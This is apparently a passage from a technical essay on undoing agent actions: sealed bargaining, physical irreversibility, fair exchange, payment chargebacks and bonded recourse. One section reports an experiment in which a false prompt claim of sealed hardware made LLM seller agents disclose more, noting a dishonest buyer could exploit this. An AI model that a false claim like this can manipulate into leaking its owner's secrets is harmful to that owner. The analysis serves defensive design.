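Suppose an invention is worth $1,000,000 with an investor's help and $400,000 without it. Under ordinary bargaining in the model, the investor can use whatever the inventor reveals without paying for it, so the inventor reveals nothing and keeps the $400,000. Inside the sealed program, the agents split the extra $600,000 evenly, so the inventor gets $700,000 and the investor gains $300,000. More generally, if the inventor could earn a share α of the value without the investor, the price is (1 + α)/2 of the value. Stephenson and colleagues prove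 that, with secure hardware and agents that faithfully serve their owners, full disclosure followed by a sale is the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither side would gain by changing its own behavior.

Real hardware is not perfectly secure, so they also calculate how valuable a secret it can protect. The firms split the secret among devices from several providers, so that any *k* of them would have to collude to reconstruct it. If each breach has a probability *p* of detection and the penalty is *C*, the largest safe value is

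k × C × (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) / (1 − p)ᵏ.

With a 20% chance of detection and a $1 million penalty, one provider can safely hold a secret worth $250,000, and three can hold one worth about $2.9 million. The formula behind these figures assumes that detecting any one breach exposes the whole group. The inequality the paper derives it from assumes that the group is exposed only if every breach is detected, which would lower the limit for three providers to about $24,000. Anyone relying on the formula would first have to settle which assumption is realistic. If a secret is worth more than the limit, the inventor in the model reveals only part of it.

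Agents can make mistakes too, for example by offering too much. The budget caps the buyer's loss, and the seller's agent can refuse an offer that is too low. In one calculation, the buyer's expected gain without the cap falls to zero when errors reach 0.4, on a scale where the most valuable invention is worth 1. With the cap, it stays positive up to 0.6. Stephenson and colleagues report no experiments, and they assume that errors don't depend on how complicated the invention is, although an agent is probably more likely to misjudge a difficult one.

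### Would agents use the protection?

*Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested whether language models disclose more when they have evidence of sealed hardware. Ten models played a seller's agent describing an invention to a buyer. There were ten inventions and five runs of each case, for 2,000 runs in all. Another model scored each reply from 0 (nothing disclosed) to 1 (everything disclosed).

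| What the seller's agent knew | All ten models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt said there was no sealed hardware | 0.303 | 0.184 | 0.294 |
| The prompt said there was | 0.445 | 0.237 | 0.569 |
| The prompt said there was, and a check passed | 0.468 | 0.640 | 0.163 |
| The prompt said there was, and a check failed | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.010 |

A failed check reduced disclosure in all ten models, while a passed check raised it in seven and lowered it in three. On average, the unsupported statement in the prompt increased disclosure far more than the passed check added, so a dishonest buyer might get an agent to disclose more by claiming that the conversation is sealed.

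The experiment did not use real sealed hardware, and the check returned a made-up result. Bottazzi and Park point out that real hardware would have hidden the replies they needed to score. They also assume that a model discloses more because it believes it is safe, but a model may hold back for other reasons. In an earlier trial with Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances, models formed fewer and weaker alliances when they had this protection.

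They suggest better training or clearer evidence. A simpler safeguard against false claims may be to have ordinary software, instead of the model, verify the attestation and give the agent the secret only if it is valid. This would not help with models that stay cautious after a valid check.

### What the outcome reveals

Even perfectly sealed bargaining discloses its result. In the example of the machine part, suppose the agents bargain in sealed hardware, agree on $80 and delete the conversation. If the seller knows that the program splits the gain evenly, it can work out the buyer's limit from the price and its own cost:

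2 × $80 − $60 = $100.

If the delivery then falls through and the seller refunds the money, the seller still knows the limit, although the buyer's agent never stated it outside the program.

A seller can also learn about the buyer's limit from failed sessions. It could tell its agent to refuse anything below $120, then $115, then $110 in successive sessions, until the agents reach a deal close to that limit. The buyer can prevent this by agreeing to only one session per purchase.

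A different pricing rule would reveal less. The program could propose a price from a public source, such as last month's average, and ask each agent only whether it accepts. If the proposal is $80 and both accept, the seller learns that the buyer's limit is at least $80. But some good deals would fail. If the average were $105, the buyer would decline, although both sides would have gained from a deal at $80.

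## Can a physical action be undone?

A buyer can send goods back, which it cannot do with a secret, but a return doesn't recover everything that went into making and moving them. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, already set physical effects apart from database records. He sorted actions by what a system has to do about them when a transaction aborts:

| Class | When the transaction aborts | Examples from Gray |
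|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | Nobody needs to undo the action | Writing to a temporary file |
| Protected | The system can undo the action, and must | Changing a database record |
| Real | The system cannot undo the action | Operating a cash dispenser or an airplane's wings |

His rule is to defer real actions until the transaction commits. The system writes each one to a log, then performs them in order after the commit. A sequence number on each action serves as an idempotency key if the system crashes partway through. For a cash dispenser, this works only if the machine itself stores the last number. If it hands over £100 and loses power before storing the number, the restarted system has no way to determine whether the customer has the money.

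Gray compares the log to the string that Theseus unwound on his way into the Labyrinth. Theseus could follow it back out, but that did not revive the Minotaur he had killed. Similarly, a system can use its log to retrace its steps, but some physical actions cannot be undone.

Garcia-Molina and Salem thought in 1987 that compensation could cover some effects outside the database. If a saga has sent a letter by mistake, it can send a second letter to explain, and if it has printed a cheque, it can send the bank a stop-payment order. They would have preferred to avoid such compensations, but thought that running the whole job as one long transaction might be worse. Both remedies can come too late, since the recipient may already have acted on the letter or cashed the cheque. Both also correct only a message or a claim to money, and neither has to return a physical object to its earlier state.

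### What a return shipment leaves behind

Suppose the buyer's order is for steel parts that the supplier cuts to size. The steel costs $4,000, and cutting takes 40 hours on the saw at $60 an hour, including wear on the blades. Freight costs $1,200 each way, and inspecting and repacking a returned load costs $200. Few other customers can use the parts, so they resell for only $3,400. The storage booking then falls through, and the buyer's agent cancels the order. The table shows the combined loss to the buyer and the supplier.

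| When the agent cancels | Joint loss |
|---|---|
| Before cutting | $0 |
| After cutting, before shipping | $3,000 |
| After shipping, if someone sells the parts at the destination | $4,200 |
| After shipping, if the parts go back to the supplier | $5,600 |

An agent that always runs the opposite of each step would choose the return shipment because it exactly reverses the delivery, even though it is the most expensive option.

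A refund only divides the loss between the buyer and the supplier. If the buyer pays for freight both ways and a $500 cancellation fee, it loses $2,900 and the supplier loses the other $2,700. The order also affects people outside the deal. The saw was busy for 40 hours, so another customer's job may have waited a week, and no payment between the buyer and the supplier can undo that delay. Similarly, in Korth and colleagues' airline example, the seats were cancelled too late to help a customer who had already been turned away.

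It is not obvious when a physical step commits. *Cordon* (2026), a design for transactions in agents' tool use, counts an outside effect as committed once the agent's software dispatches it. This is a sensible precaution, because the agent no longer controls the effect after that point. But if an agent orders cut material on Monday, the supplier may not start cutting until Wednesday, and cancelling before then costs almost nothing. Only the supplier knows when cutting will start, so the agent needs the supplier to put a cancellation deadline in the terms.

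### When running a step backwards does harm

A robot that has lifted a heavy part can undo its grip by opening its hand, but this drops the part. If it instead retraces its path to the shelf, it may hit something that another machine has since put there. A robot that has poured acid into a flask of water cannot take the acid out. It can neutralise the acid with an alkali, but this leaves salty water and gives off heat, so the mixture may spit or boil if the robot adds the alkali too quickly.

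Stopping can be dangerous too. Switching everything off during a reaction that gives off heat also stops the stirring and cooling, so the flask may overheat. It is usually safer to close the feed and keep stirring and cooling. The flask then contains a half-reacted mixture, which is neither the starting materials nor the product.

A saga is supposed to end either completed or compensated, and that flask is in neither state. For each physical step, someone has to define in advance a safe stopping state, how long it stays safe, and who will deal with it. In Gray's account, a compensating transaction that can do nothing else might send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this". That is a reasonable last resort if the cooling keeps running until the person arrives.

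### How robots and automated laboratories recover

Recent tests of robots mostly measure forward recovery. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) tested AI agents that control robots directly. By the end of an episode, the agents had recovered from 57.7% of the failed actions analyzed, or 60.7% if every episode counts equally. One agent failed to grasp a ball inside a cup, so it lifted the cup with the ball in it, which still prepared for the pour it was working towards. Putting everything back first would not have helped. The recovery rates don't measure how much time or material the failed attempts used.

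In laboratory work, the failed attempts often use up the sample. *BioAgent* (2026) describes a system that carries out long laboratory protocols as a series of separate skills. With recovery switched off, the skills succeeded 96.9% of the time on average. If steps fail independently of one another, the chance of getting through 24 of them is

0.969²⁴ ≈ 47%.

The longer of the two test protocols had 31 steps, and the result was close to this estimate. Twenty of 40 runs completed the first 24 steps without recovery, and 30 of 40 did with it. This corresponds to a drop in the average failure rate per step from about 2.8% to 1.2%. The gain is large, but its exact size is uncertain with 40 runs in each group.

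*BioAgent* also sorts 33 failures that ended a run by their main cause:

| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| Alignment or contact | 16 |
| State of the liquid | 9 |
| Transition between steps | 4 |
| Timing | 4 |

A robot can in principle correct an alignment error by moving again, although 16 of these errors still ended the run. The 13 liquid or timing failures are probably harder to repair. If a sample has sat too long or has the wrong volume, repeating the last movement doesn't help, and the laboratory may have to start again with fresh material.

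It is better to catch a failure before the next step makes it permanent. *LabRobFail* (2026), a benchmark for robots in chemical laboratories, tests whether models can tell when a failure began and how serious it is. It also includes a model that uses images and text to report failures and how to correct them. When this model supervised robots in real time, their task success rose by 4 to 16 percentage points. That gain is useful, but it does not show how often the warning came in time to save the materials.

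### Holding an effect until nothing can withdraw it

Fault-tolerance researchers met the same difficulty in groups of programs that exchange messages. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, calls it the output commit problem and cites Strom and Yemini's 1985 work on it. After a crash, the programs can return to an earlier consistent state, but a printer cannot unprint a character and a cash machine cannot recover the money it has paid out. The system must therefore hold an output until it can guarantee that no future crash will wipe out the computation behind it.

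Suppose one of the buyer's programs receives a corrected drawing and tells a second program that the parts should be 42 cm long, not 40. The second program sends the cutting order to the supplier. The first program then crashes before saving the corrected drawing to disk and restarts with the old one. The buyer's records now call for 40 cm parts while the supplier is cutting 42 cm ones.

Strom and Yemini's patent, *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, describes a method that prevents this without making every program wait for the disk:

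1. Each program attaches to every message a list showing, for each program in the system, the latest input on which the message depends.
2. The programs save their inputs to disk in the background and carry on working.
3. A message that is leaving the system waits until every input behind it is on disk.

In the example, the cutting order would be held until the first program had saved the drawing. If that program crashed before saving it, the second would roll back too, and the supplier would never have received the order.

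How long a program must wait before it can safely release an output depends on the recovery method. Elnozahy and colleagues rank release as fastest when programs save every input before acting on it, though this slows all their other work. Release is slow under Strom and Yemini's approach because a program may first have to ask others to save their inputs. Programs that save restart points independently and keep no log can never safely release an output.

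Even the slow methods add little to a job that takes 40 hours on a saw. The delay in a saga can be much longer, because a later step can reverse a decision even if nothing has crashed. To be sure the cutting order will stand, the agent has to hold it until the storage company has confirmed. As with interrupting the user to check an order, waiting is worthwhile only if the expected loss it avoids is greater than its cost. Suppose the storage company takes two days to answer and each day's delay costs the buyer $150, so waiting costs $300. If the buyer would lose $3,000 when storage fails after the supplier has cut the parts, waiting is worthwhile only when storage has more than a 10% chance of failing. At the 5% chance in the earlier example, the agent should let the supplier start cutting.

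As with delayed payments, the agent has to know how long to wait. Li tested this with online requests that took 90 seconds to go through. Agents got exactly the right result in 43% of runs when they waited 60 seconds before checking, and in 99% when they waited 120 seconds. The longer wait raised the average time per task to 3.8 minutes, from 2.9 for agents with no waiting rule. For a supplier's saw, the agent has no fixed schedule to rely on unless the supplier publishes one.

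The receiver can also reduce the problems caused by the delay. The patent proposes two acknowledgements, one when a message arrives and another when the sender no longer needs to keep it for recovery. A supplier could likewise confirm receipt of an order at once and confirm separately when it becomes binding. With only the later confirmation, the buyer's agent might time out and send the order twice.

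Another way to save time is to start work early and keep the results private until they pass a check, as *TomasuLLM* (2026) does with an agent's tool calls. This works well for files, which the software can copy, but it is harder when only a real action can produce the result, such as the version number a service loads when it restarts. A supplier could work out the cutting plan early, but it cannot cut the steel provisionally.

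Not all agent software holds its effects back. In the systems that Khan analyses, changes to the agents' shared records take effect together or not at all, but emails and payments go out while the operation is still running, so aborting it doesn't recall them. Holding an effect back also protects only against losing or reversing the decision behind it. If the agent has misread the drawing, a correctly logged order will still produce the wrong parts. The wait does give a person time to check the order, and Waghmare and Sufi would require such a check for changes to physical equipment.

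### Three rules and where they fail

The first rule is to rehearse the physical step in simulation, where a mistake wastes only computing time. A simulated cut would show that the parts don't fit the buyer's drawing. But a simulation is better at showing that a plan is wrong than that it is right, because it includes only the problems its makers thought of. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026), a survey of laboratories that choose and run their own experiments, lists clogged dispensers, mixtures that set too early, ageing chemicals and instruments that drift. It also warns that overconfident models can keep choosing experiments that look promising in a predictive model but fail in the lab.

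Putting the physical step last is another form of Gray's deferral, with the same logic as placing the pivot late in a saga. It fails when another step needs the physical result. For example, the freight company may want the weight of the finished parts before it quotes a price, and a laboratory often cannot choose its next experiment until it has run the current one. A saga with two physical steps has the same problem as one with two pivots. The supplier has to cut the parts before it can ship them, so if the shipment is cancelled, it still has the cut steel.

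The remaining option is to divide the step into small stages and check after each. The supplier could cut a tenth of the parts and send photographs and measurements before it goes on. An error in the dimensions would then cost about $300 instead of $3,000, assuming the wrong parts fetch the same price. If the chance of such an error is 5%, the trial batch saves

0.05 × ($3,000 − $300) = $135

on average. At $100 to set up the saw a second time, that is just worth doing. Cutting in ten separate batches would add $900 in set-up costs and would not pay.

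Working in stages helps only with errors that show up early, so a trial batch doesn't protect against a storage company that cancels a week later. Some steps, such as firing a batch of pottery, also have no useful halfway point. In chemistry, a small trial may even mislead, because a flask loses heat much faster for its volume than a large tank. A reaction that stays cool in the flask can overheat in the tank.

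## What if the counterparty refuses to undo its part?

Cutting a trial batch first limits how much steel a mistake can spoil, but the buyer still needs the supplier to refund the payment for the rest. The saga pattern depends on the supplier being willing to do this. Retrying a compensation until it works makes sense only if the supplier has at worst crashed or gone offline.

A supplier that holds a $5,000 deposit and must refund $4,500 of it after a cancellation keeps that $4,500 if it refuses. Repeating the request won't change its answer, so the buyer's saga stays stuck with the freight cancelled and the order still in place.

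A refusal can also be hard to recognise. The supplier may offer half the money, or delay its answers until its own refund deadline has passed. It may be willing but unable to pay, like the supplier that had already spent the deposit on wages. The buyer's log looks much the same in all these cases, so the agent needs a rule for when to stop retrying and start a dispute, such as after one explicit refusal or three days of silence.

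In *Cross-chain Deals and Adversarial Commerce*, Herlihy, Liskov and Shrira (2019) replace the usual distinction between working and crashed machines with one between compliant parties, who follow the agreed protocol, and deviating parties, who do not. They set no limit on how many parties deviate, and they don't assume that deviating parties act in their own interest, since a foreign power might pay to disrupt an economy.

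### Why two parties cannot guarantee a fair exchange

An undo is itself an exchange. The buyer sends back the goods, or gives up its claim to them, and the supplier sends back the money. If the buyer goes first, the supplier can keep both, and if the supplier goes first, the buyer can. Computer scientists call the general problem fair exchange. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, in *Fair Exchange*, a survey of the field, set three requirements for a protocol that solves it:

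- If both parties follow the protocol and their items match the agreed descriptions, each ends up with the other's item.
- A party that follows the protocol always reaches an end, either success or abort.
- If someone misbehaves, no honest party loses anything valuable.

Two parties who distrust each other cannot meet all three on their own if messages can take any length of time and neither can recall what it has sent. Pagnia and Gärtner devoted a 1999 technical report to this result, and the survey credits the proof to Even and Yacobi in 1980. The proof assumes that a fair protocol exists and derives a contradiction:

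1. The protocol has to finish, so there is some round in which the buyer first has enough information to obtain the supplier's item.
2. The supplier sends the message that completes this information only if it can already obtain the buyer's item. Otherwise it would risk ending up with nothing.
3. So there was an earlier moment when the supplier could obtain the buyer's item and the buyer could not yet obtain the supplier's.
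4. If the supplier stops at that moment, it has both items. The protocol was therefore not fair.

Some protocols shrink the advantage without removing it. Two parties can reveal their decryption keys to each other bit by bit, so if one stops early, the other has only a few bits left to guess. This works only if both have similar computing power. Other protocols use *n* rounds of messages to reduce the chance of an unfair ending to about 1 in *n*. A hundred rounds would cut the expected loss on a $4,500 refund to about $45. However, Pagnia and colleagues consider these protocols impractical because they need special kinds of items or unusual assumptions about the network.

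The simple solution is a trustee, a third party that both sides trust. Each side sends its item to the trustee, who checks both and then forwards them. But the trustee has to be available for every deal and know what a correct item looks like. Research on trading between software agents also considers reputation and locking as safeguards. *(Im)possibility of Safe Exchange Mechanism Design* finds that what is achievable depends on how general the exchange is and whether a third party is available.

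### Calling on the third party only in a dispute

Asokan, Shoup and Waidner (1997), in *Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures*, designed a protocol that needs the third party only when one side cheats or crashes. It is called optimistic because it assumes most deals will go well. Asokan and colleagues emphasise that either side can also force a timely and fair ending without the other's cooperation, which is not possible in a saga.

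Pagnia and colleagues describe versions of this idea for selling digital products. Suppose a buyer's agent wants a design file that costs $500.

1. The seller encrypts the file and sends it to the buyer. It adds a copy of the key that only the trustee can read, and signs a commitment to the file's description and price.
2. The buyer checks the signature and pays.
3. The seller sends the key. In most deals this is the end, and the trustee never hears of it.
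4. If the key does not arrive, the buyer takes the seller's signed commitment to the trustee, who decrypts the spare copy and hands it over.
5. If the file turns out to be the wrong one, the trustee revokes the payment, provided the payment system allows it. Otherwise the buyer has signed evidence for a court.

The trustee can help because it can produce the missing item (the key) or take back the one already sent (the payment). Pagnia and colleagues conclude that whoever holds a revocable item should send it first, and whoever holds an item the trustee could produce should wait. A buyer using a revocable payment method can therefore safely pay before delivery. But a trustee cannot produce steel parts on demand or force their return.

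They also warn that nobody should be able to revoke their own item. A buyer with that power could complete a sale properly and then take its money back.

Compensation ranks fairly low on their scale of fairness because the injured party gets a substitute for what it wanted. It also lets a buyer cheat by asking for compensation for goods it received. For deals that cannot be fair while they are running, Asokan's thesis, *Fairness in Electronic Commerce*, offers a fallback in which each side collects enough evidence to restore fairness later through a dispute. A saga's log should therefore include the supplier's signed terms and replies as well as the buyer's own requests.

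*Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage* (Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues) proves that in any fair, timely and optimistic protocol, a party that waits for the other side before calling the third party gives the other side an advantage. For a while, the other side can choose whether the deal goes through. A hotel holding an airline's signed order could use that time to show the order to another airline and ask for a higher price. Short deadlines limit the damage but make it more likely that a slow message triggers an unnecessary dispute.

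### No honest party ends up worse off

Herlihy and colleagues accept that nobody can enforce an all-or-nothing outcome on parties who may deviate. They replace it with three weaker promises:

- Every compliant party ends with an outcome that it finds acceptable. Every party has to accept the full deal and no deal at all, and each can add other outcomes in advance.
- No asset of a compliant party stays in escrow forever.
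- If everyone complies and is content with the deal, all the transfers happen. This holds only while messages arrive within a known time.

In their example, Bob is selling two theatre tickets for 100 coins, and Carol will pay 101. Alice, a broker, wants to connect them and keep the extra coin. The tickets and the coins are on separate blockchains, public ledgers that nobody can secretly alter. Alice starts with neither the tickets nor the coins.

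1. Bob puts the tickets in escrow with a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain. Carol does the same with her 101 coins on the other blockchain.
2. For each asset, the program records who will own it if the deal commits and who will own it if the deal aborts. At first, both entries name the original owner.
3. The parties make tentative transfers. The tickets pass from Bob to Alice to Carol, and the coins pass from Carol to Alice, who sends 100 on to Bob. Only the entries for a successful deal change.
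4. Each party checks what it would receive and decides whether to commit. If the deal commits, the programs hand over the assets, and if it aborts, they return them to Bob and Carol.

Alice can't be left with tickets she cannot sell, and nobody has to rely on a compensating transaction that someone else could refuse to run. This arrangement resembles try-confirm-cancel, except that a program holds the asset instead of the firm that owns it, so the owner cannot release or resell it early.

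Some of the trusted third party's role remains. A program on one blockchain cannot read the other, so before a deadline somebody has to bring it proof of what happened there. Herlihy and colleagues sketch a proof that if messages can be late by any amount, the parties need a single ledger that they all consult. That ledger then does much of what the third party did.

"No worse off" also refers only to the assets a party holds, not to when it gets them back. If Carol withdraws an hour before the play starts, Bob gets his tickets back, which is an acceptable outcome in the model, but he may no longer find a buyer. Similarly, a hotel that recovers its room at midnight on Friday may not be able to sell it for that night.

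The model covers only transfers on a ledger, and Herlihy and colleagues explicitly exclude paper tickets sent by post. A smart contract could hold the buyer's $5,000 until the steel parts arrive, but someone would have to report the delivery to it, and that person could be wrong or dishonest. The public ledger would also be a poor fit for the airline that books 300 rooms, because the three hotels could look up one another's deals.

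Declaring acceptable outcomes in advance is useful even without a blockchain. Herlihy and colleagues mention a party that expects three items for three payments but would settle for two items for two payments. The airline could similarly accept any subset of its three hotels, but the buyer of the steel parts could not accept just any subset of its purchases, because freight is useless to it without storage space.

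### The $500 million that lenders would not return

On 11 August 2020, Citibank meant to send $7.8 million in interest to the lenders of Revlon, a cosmetics company. It also sent them about $894 million of its own money, the loan's entire remaining principal, three years before it was due (*In re Citibank*, Second Circuit, 2022).

To keep the principal inside the bank, the staff had to fill in three fields in their software but filled in only one. Three people approved the payment. The screen warned that money was about to leave the bank but gave no amount, and the employee clicked "yes" because he expected the interest to leave.

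A routine check revealed the error the next morning. From about 2:25 that afternoon, Citibank sent the lenders notices asking for the money back. In saga terms, these notices were the compensation, and Citibank retried it three times, sending a second set that evening, a third the next day, and another a few days later that described the return as a legal obligation.

Managers acting for about 200 lenders returned roughly $385 million, but ten managers acting for 126 lenders kept about $500 million. They had a clear reason to refuse. The loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar because investors believed Revlon was deeply insolvent, so a lender that returned $1,000,000 would have got back a claim worth $200,000 to $300,000. Refusing was worth about $350 million to $400 million to the group, and a fifth notice would not have changed that.

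New York law normally requires people to return a mistaken payment. An exception called discharge for value protects a creditor who receives what it is owed, as long as it did not cause the mistake or know of it. Two courts applied the exception differently:

| Ruling | Result | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Trial court, 16 February 2021 | The lenders could keep the money | They had received exactly what Revlon owed them and had no notice of a mistake |
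| Appeals court, 8 September 2022 | The court set aside the first ruling and sent the case back | The managers did have notice, and the loan was not yet due |

The date of the first ruling comes from the law firm Choate (2022). On the question of notice, the Second Circuit recounts that someone at Allstate, one of the ten managers, asked colleagues whether the payment could be a mistake. None of the ten managers asked Citibank or Revlon.

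The second ruling came 758 days after the payment, even though conditions were unusually good. Citibank knew who had the money, the parties agreed on most of the facts, and the trial court quickly barred the managers from moving the funds. An agent that has paid an unfamiliar firm abroad may have none of these advantages, and few owners would go to court for two years over $4,500.

The exception could also affect ordinary agent mistakes. If an agent pays a supplier's $5,000 deposit twice while the buyer has an overdue $5,000 invoice from the same supplier, the supplier might argue that the second payment settled the invoice. This time the debt would be due.

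### Which payments can a buyer force back?

Citibank had sent its money by wire, a bank transfer that the sender normally cannot reverse. The payment method therefore determines in advance how much harm a refusal can do.

| Method | Who can force a refund | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Card | The buyer's bank, under the card network's rules | The buyer needs an accepted reason and must act in time, and the seller can contest |
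| Direct debit | The buyer's bank | The right to a refund varies by scheme and is often weaker for businesses |
| Bank transfer | Normally only a court | The bank can ask for the money back, but the recipient can usually refuse |
| Stablecoin | Nobody, once the transfer is complete | The buyer depends on the seller, unless it paid into escrow |

A buyer that paid by card can ask its bank for a chargeback if the goods never arrive, or if the seller promised a refund and didn't pay it. The buyer's bank takes the money from the seller's bank, which recovers it from the seller. If the seller has disappeared, the seller's bank bears the loss, so banks often hold back part of a risky seller's income as a reserve, which works much like a bond.

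If the supplier's terms promise a $4,500 refund after a cancellation, the buyer has a good chance of recovering it through a chargeback. The agent has to keep the terms, the cancellation request and the reply, and its owner has to file within the time limit, which is often around 120 days. If the terms made the deposit nonrefundable, the chargeback will probably fail.

Chargebacks are less useful when the agent itself made the mistake. If an agent buys an unsuitable laptop within its budget, the seller has broken no promise, and a Verifiable Intent record would help the seller contest the chargeback. The outcome is less clear when an agent exceeds its instructions, because the owner did give it access to the card.

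Under the main European direct debit scheme, the payer can have a debit refunded within eight weeks without giving a reason. Pagnia and colleagues warn against this power because a buyer could use it after a proper sale. The European scheme for businesses gives no such right for debits that the payer authorised, so the right would not cover most purchases between firms.

Some countries have added fraud protection for bank transfers. Since October 2024, for example, British payment firms have had to reimburse many people whom criminals tricked into sending money. The rule does not cover an ordinary dispute with a genuine supplier that keeps a deposit.

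A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar. Agents can send stablecoins at any hour and in tiny amounts, which makes them attractive for automated purchases. Some issuers can freeze the tokens at an address, usually when the authorities ask, but freezing the supplier's tokens doesn't return them to the buyer. A buyer that wants protection has to send the money to an escrow program instead of the supplier, which the supplier has to agree to beforehand.

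Sellers often charge less for payment methods that buyers cannot reverse. Suppose the supplier offers $100 off for paying by bank transfer instead of by card, and a card chargeback would recover $4,500 in 80% of cases, or $3,600 on average. The card is the better choice if the chance of needing a chargeback is above 100 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 2.8%. The chance is probably higher than that with an unknown supplier and lower with one that has refunded the buyer many times.

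### Posting a bond before the agent acts

A bond gives the injured party money that the other side cannot refuse to hand over. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*, apply this to damage that an agent does to a customer's systems. The firm that operates the agent posts the bond, and the customer can claim on it. Their system, Recourse, works in five steps:

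1. **Contract and bond.** The operator registers what the agent may do, to which data, how to repair a mistake, which losses count, how to calculate the payout, what evidence is necessary, and the deadlines. It locks a bond in a vault, a smart contract that neither side controls.
2. **Action.** The agent may act only if the bond covers every open claim plus the largest payout the new action could cause.
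3. **Receipt.** Software between the agent and the tool signs a record of the data before and after the action.
4. **Recovery.** If the action goes wrong, the software first runs the agreed repair, such as restoring a backup. It then signs a second receipt that records what is still missing.
5. **Payout.** A formula turns the receipts into a sum. For a set period, anyone can challenge the claim by posting a bond of their own. If nobody does, the vault pays, even if the operator objects. If someone does, or if the evidence is incomplete, an arbitrator decides.

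Suppose the contract pays $2 for each lost row of a database and $5 for each minute of downtime, up to $1,000. The agent deletes 1,000 rows by mistake, and a backup restores 900 of them in half an hour. The payout is

100 × $2 + 30 × $5 = $350.

Because the repair comes first, the bond covers only the damage that remains. A system that paid before the repair would have to estimate the loss of all 1,000 rows, even though the backup could restore most of them.

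A claim can go through the automatic route if the tool's provider signed the receipts or if anyone can check them against public records. If only the operator's own software signed them, the claim goes to arbitration, because the operator could have falsified them.

### What the tests of Recourse showed

Bindschaedler and colleagues ran a simulated agent on a Postgres database and injected faults. They measured harm in artificial units, where one deleted row counts as one unit.

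| System | Harm done | Repaired | Paid out | Left uncompensated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission checks and local repair | 6,796 | 1,796 | 0 | 5,000 |
| A person approves actions, with no repair | 3,967 | 0 | 0 | 3,967 |
| Escrow held by one central platform | 5,464 | 1,796 | 1,198 | 2,470 |
| Recourse | 5,464 | 1,796 | 1,198 | 2,470 |

A stand-in for Atomix, which compensates for what it can and holds back the rest, did no better than the first row. Recourse cut the uncompensated harm by 2,530 units, or about half. But the systems did not let through the same actions, and the saving has two parts:

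- 6,796 − 5,464 = 1,332 units came from running fewer harmful actions.
- 1,198 units came from payouts.

More than half of the improvement therefore came from prevention. A system that refused the same actions and made the same repairs, but had no bond, would have left 3,668 units uncompensated, and the bond covered only about a third of these.

Escrow on one central platform did exactly as well, because the simulation gave it the same payout rule. The reason to use a blockchain is therefore that firms may not trust the platform, which could refuse to pay, block a dispute, or close down and take its records with it. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue from the design that their vault avoids these problems, but the simulation did not test any of them. Two firms that already trust the same marketplace would get the same protection from its escrow with a simpler system.

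The automatic route also depends on somebody checking the claims. In a separate set of simulations, the uncompensated loss was 3,782 units when everyone followed the rules, but rose to 18,853 when claimants inflated their losses and nobody challenged them.

Whether anyone checks depends on the size of the bonds. Suppose the claimant and the challenger each post a bond of *b*, and the loser forfeits it to the winner. If inspecting the claim costs *c*, a challenge pays off only when the chance that the claim is false is above

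(1 + c/b) / 2.

If inspection costs $20 and bonds are $1,000, a challenger needs to be 51% sure to expect a profit. With $25 bonds it needs to be 90% sure, and with $20 bonds it can never profit. Small claims may therefore go unchecked, and Bindschaedler and colleagues expect this to last until someone pays people to watch. The operator has another reason to check because its own money is at stake, but one that runs thousands of agents may not look at each small claim.

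The system also wrongly rejected 58% of claims when challengers colluded and captured half of the dispute votes. A bond worth ten maximum payouts covered bursts of eight simultaneous failures but fell 2,983 units short with sixteen. Agents that share a model and a prompt may well make the same mistake for many customers at once, so an operator should not assume that failures will arrive one at a time.

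All of this comes from a simulation whose faults, rules and expected answers Bindschaedler and colleagues wrote themselves. They also ran Recourse against a real Postgres database, a Git repository and an imitation of a cloud service, but all three were on one machine under their control. The receipts were therefore the operator's own, and their rules send such receipts to arbitration. The automatic route needs signatures from independent providers, which the software cannot yet obtain. On a public test network they used a stand-in for the arbitrator, so nobody has yet contested a claim over real money.

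The cost of a claim is also uncertain. With ether, the currency used to pay the network's fees, at $3,000, an undisputed claim would cost about six cents at the fee level measured on the test network, though the paper puts it at less than a cent. At a much higher fee level that the paper also considers, it would cost $278, or 28% of the largest possible payout.

### How large does a bond have to be?

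Suppose the supplier, instead of an agent's operator, posts a bond to guarantee refunds. If it refuses to return the $4,500, it keeps that money but loses its bond *B* with probability *q*. For money alone, it complies only if

q × B ≥ $4,500.

With *q* = 0.9, the bond must be at least $5,000. If refusing would also lose the supplier $1,000 of expected profit from the buyer's future orders, a bond of about $3,900 ($3,500 ÷ 0.9) is enough.

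| Chance of losing the bond after a refusal | Smallest bond that makes refusing unprofitable |
|---|---|
| 90% | $5,000 |
| 50% | $9,000 |
| 10% | $45,000 |

The chance falls if the buyer's evidence is weak, the arbitrator makes mistakes or the agent misses the deadline for a claim. Good records therefore reduce the bond the buyer has to ask for. At a 10% chance, the bond would be nine times the deposit, and most suppliers would rather lose the order than post it.

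The supplier must also stand to lose the whole bond. Recourse pays no more than the remaining loss, so a supplier that refused the $4,500 refund would lose at most $4,500, and only nine times out of ten. Its expected loss would be at most $4,050, so refusing would leave it at least $450 better off on average than complying. Deterring refusal therefore takes a penalty on top of the refund that compensates the buyer.

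A single bond also must not cover too many deals. A supplier with 20 open orders and one $5,000 bond could refuse every refund, keep $90,000 and lose only the bond. Recourse guards against a similar problem by counting all open claims before it accepts another action. The supplier would need to lock up $100,000 to back all 20 orders at $5,000 each.

Locking up $5,000 for 60 days at 8% interest costs about $66, which the supplier will probably pass on. In the buyer's saga, the storage booking has a 5% chance of failing, so a supplier that always refused to cancel would cost the buyer 0.05 × $4,500 = $225 per order on average. The bond is therefore worth $66 only if the chance of a refusal is above about 29%. A bond makes more sense if it also covers failure to deliver, or if cancellations are common.

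If the arbitrator easily believes complaints, the buyer may also cheat by claiming that a refund never came and trying to collect twice. The arbitrator can quickly check that claim against the bank's record, but deciding whether the parts matched the drawing is much harder.

### What bonds leave uncovered

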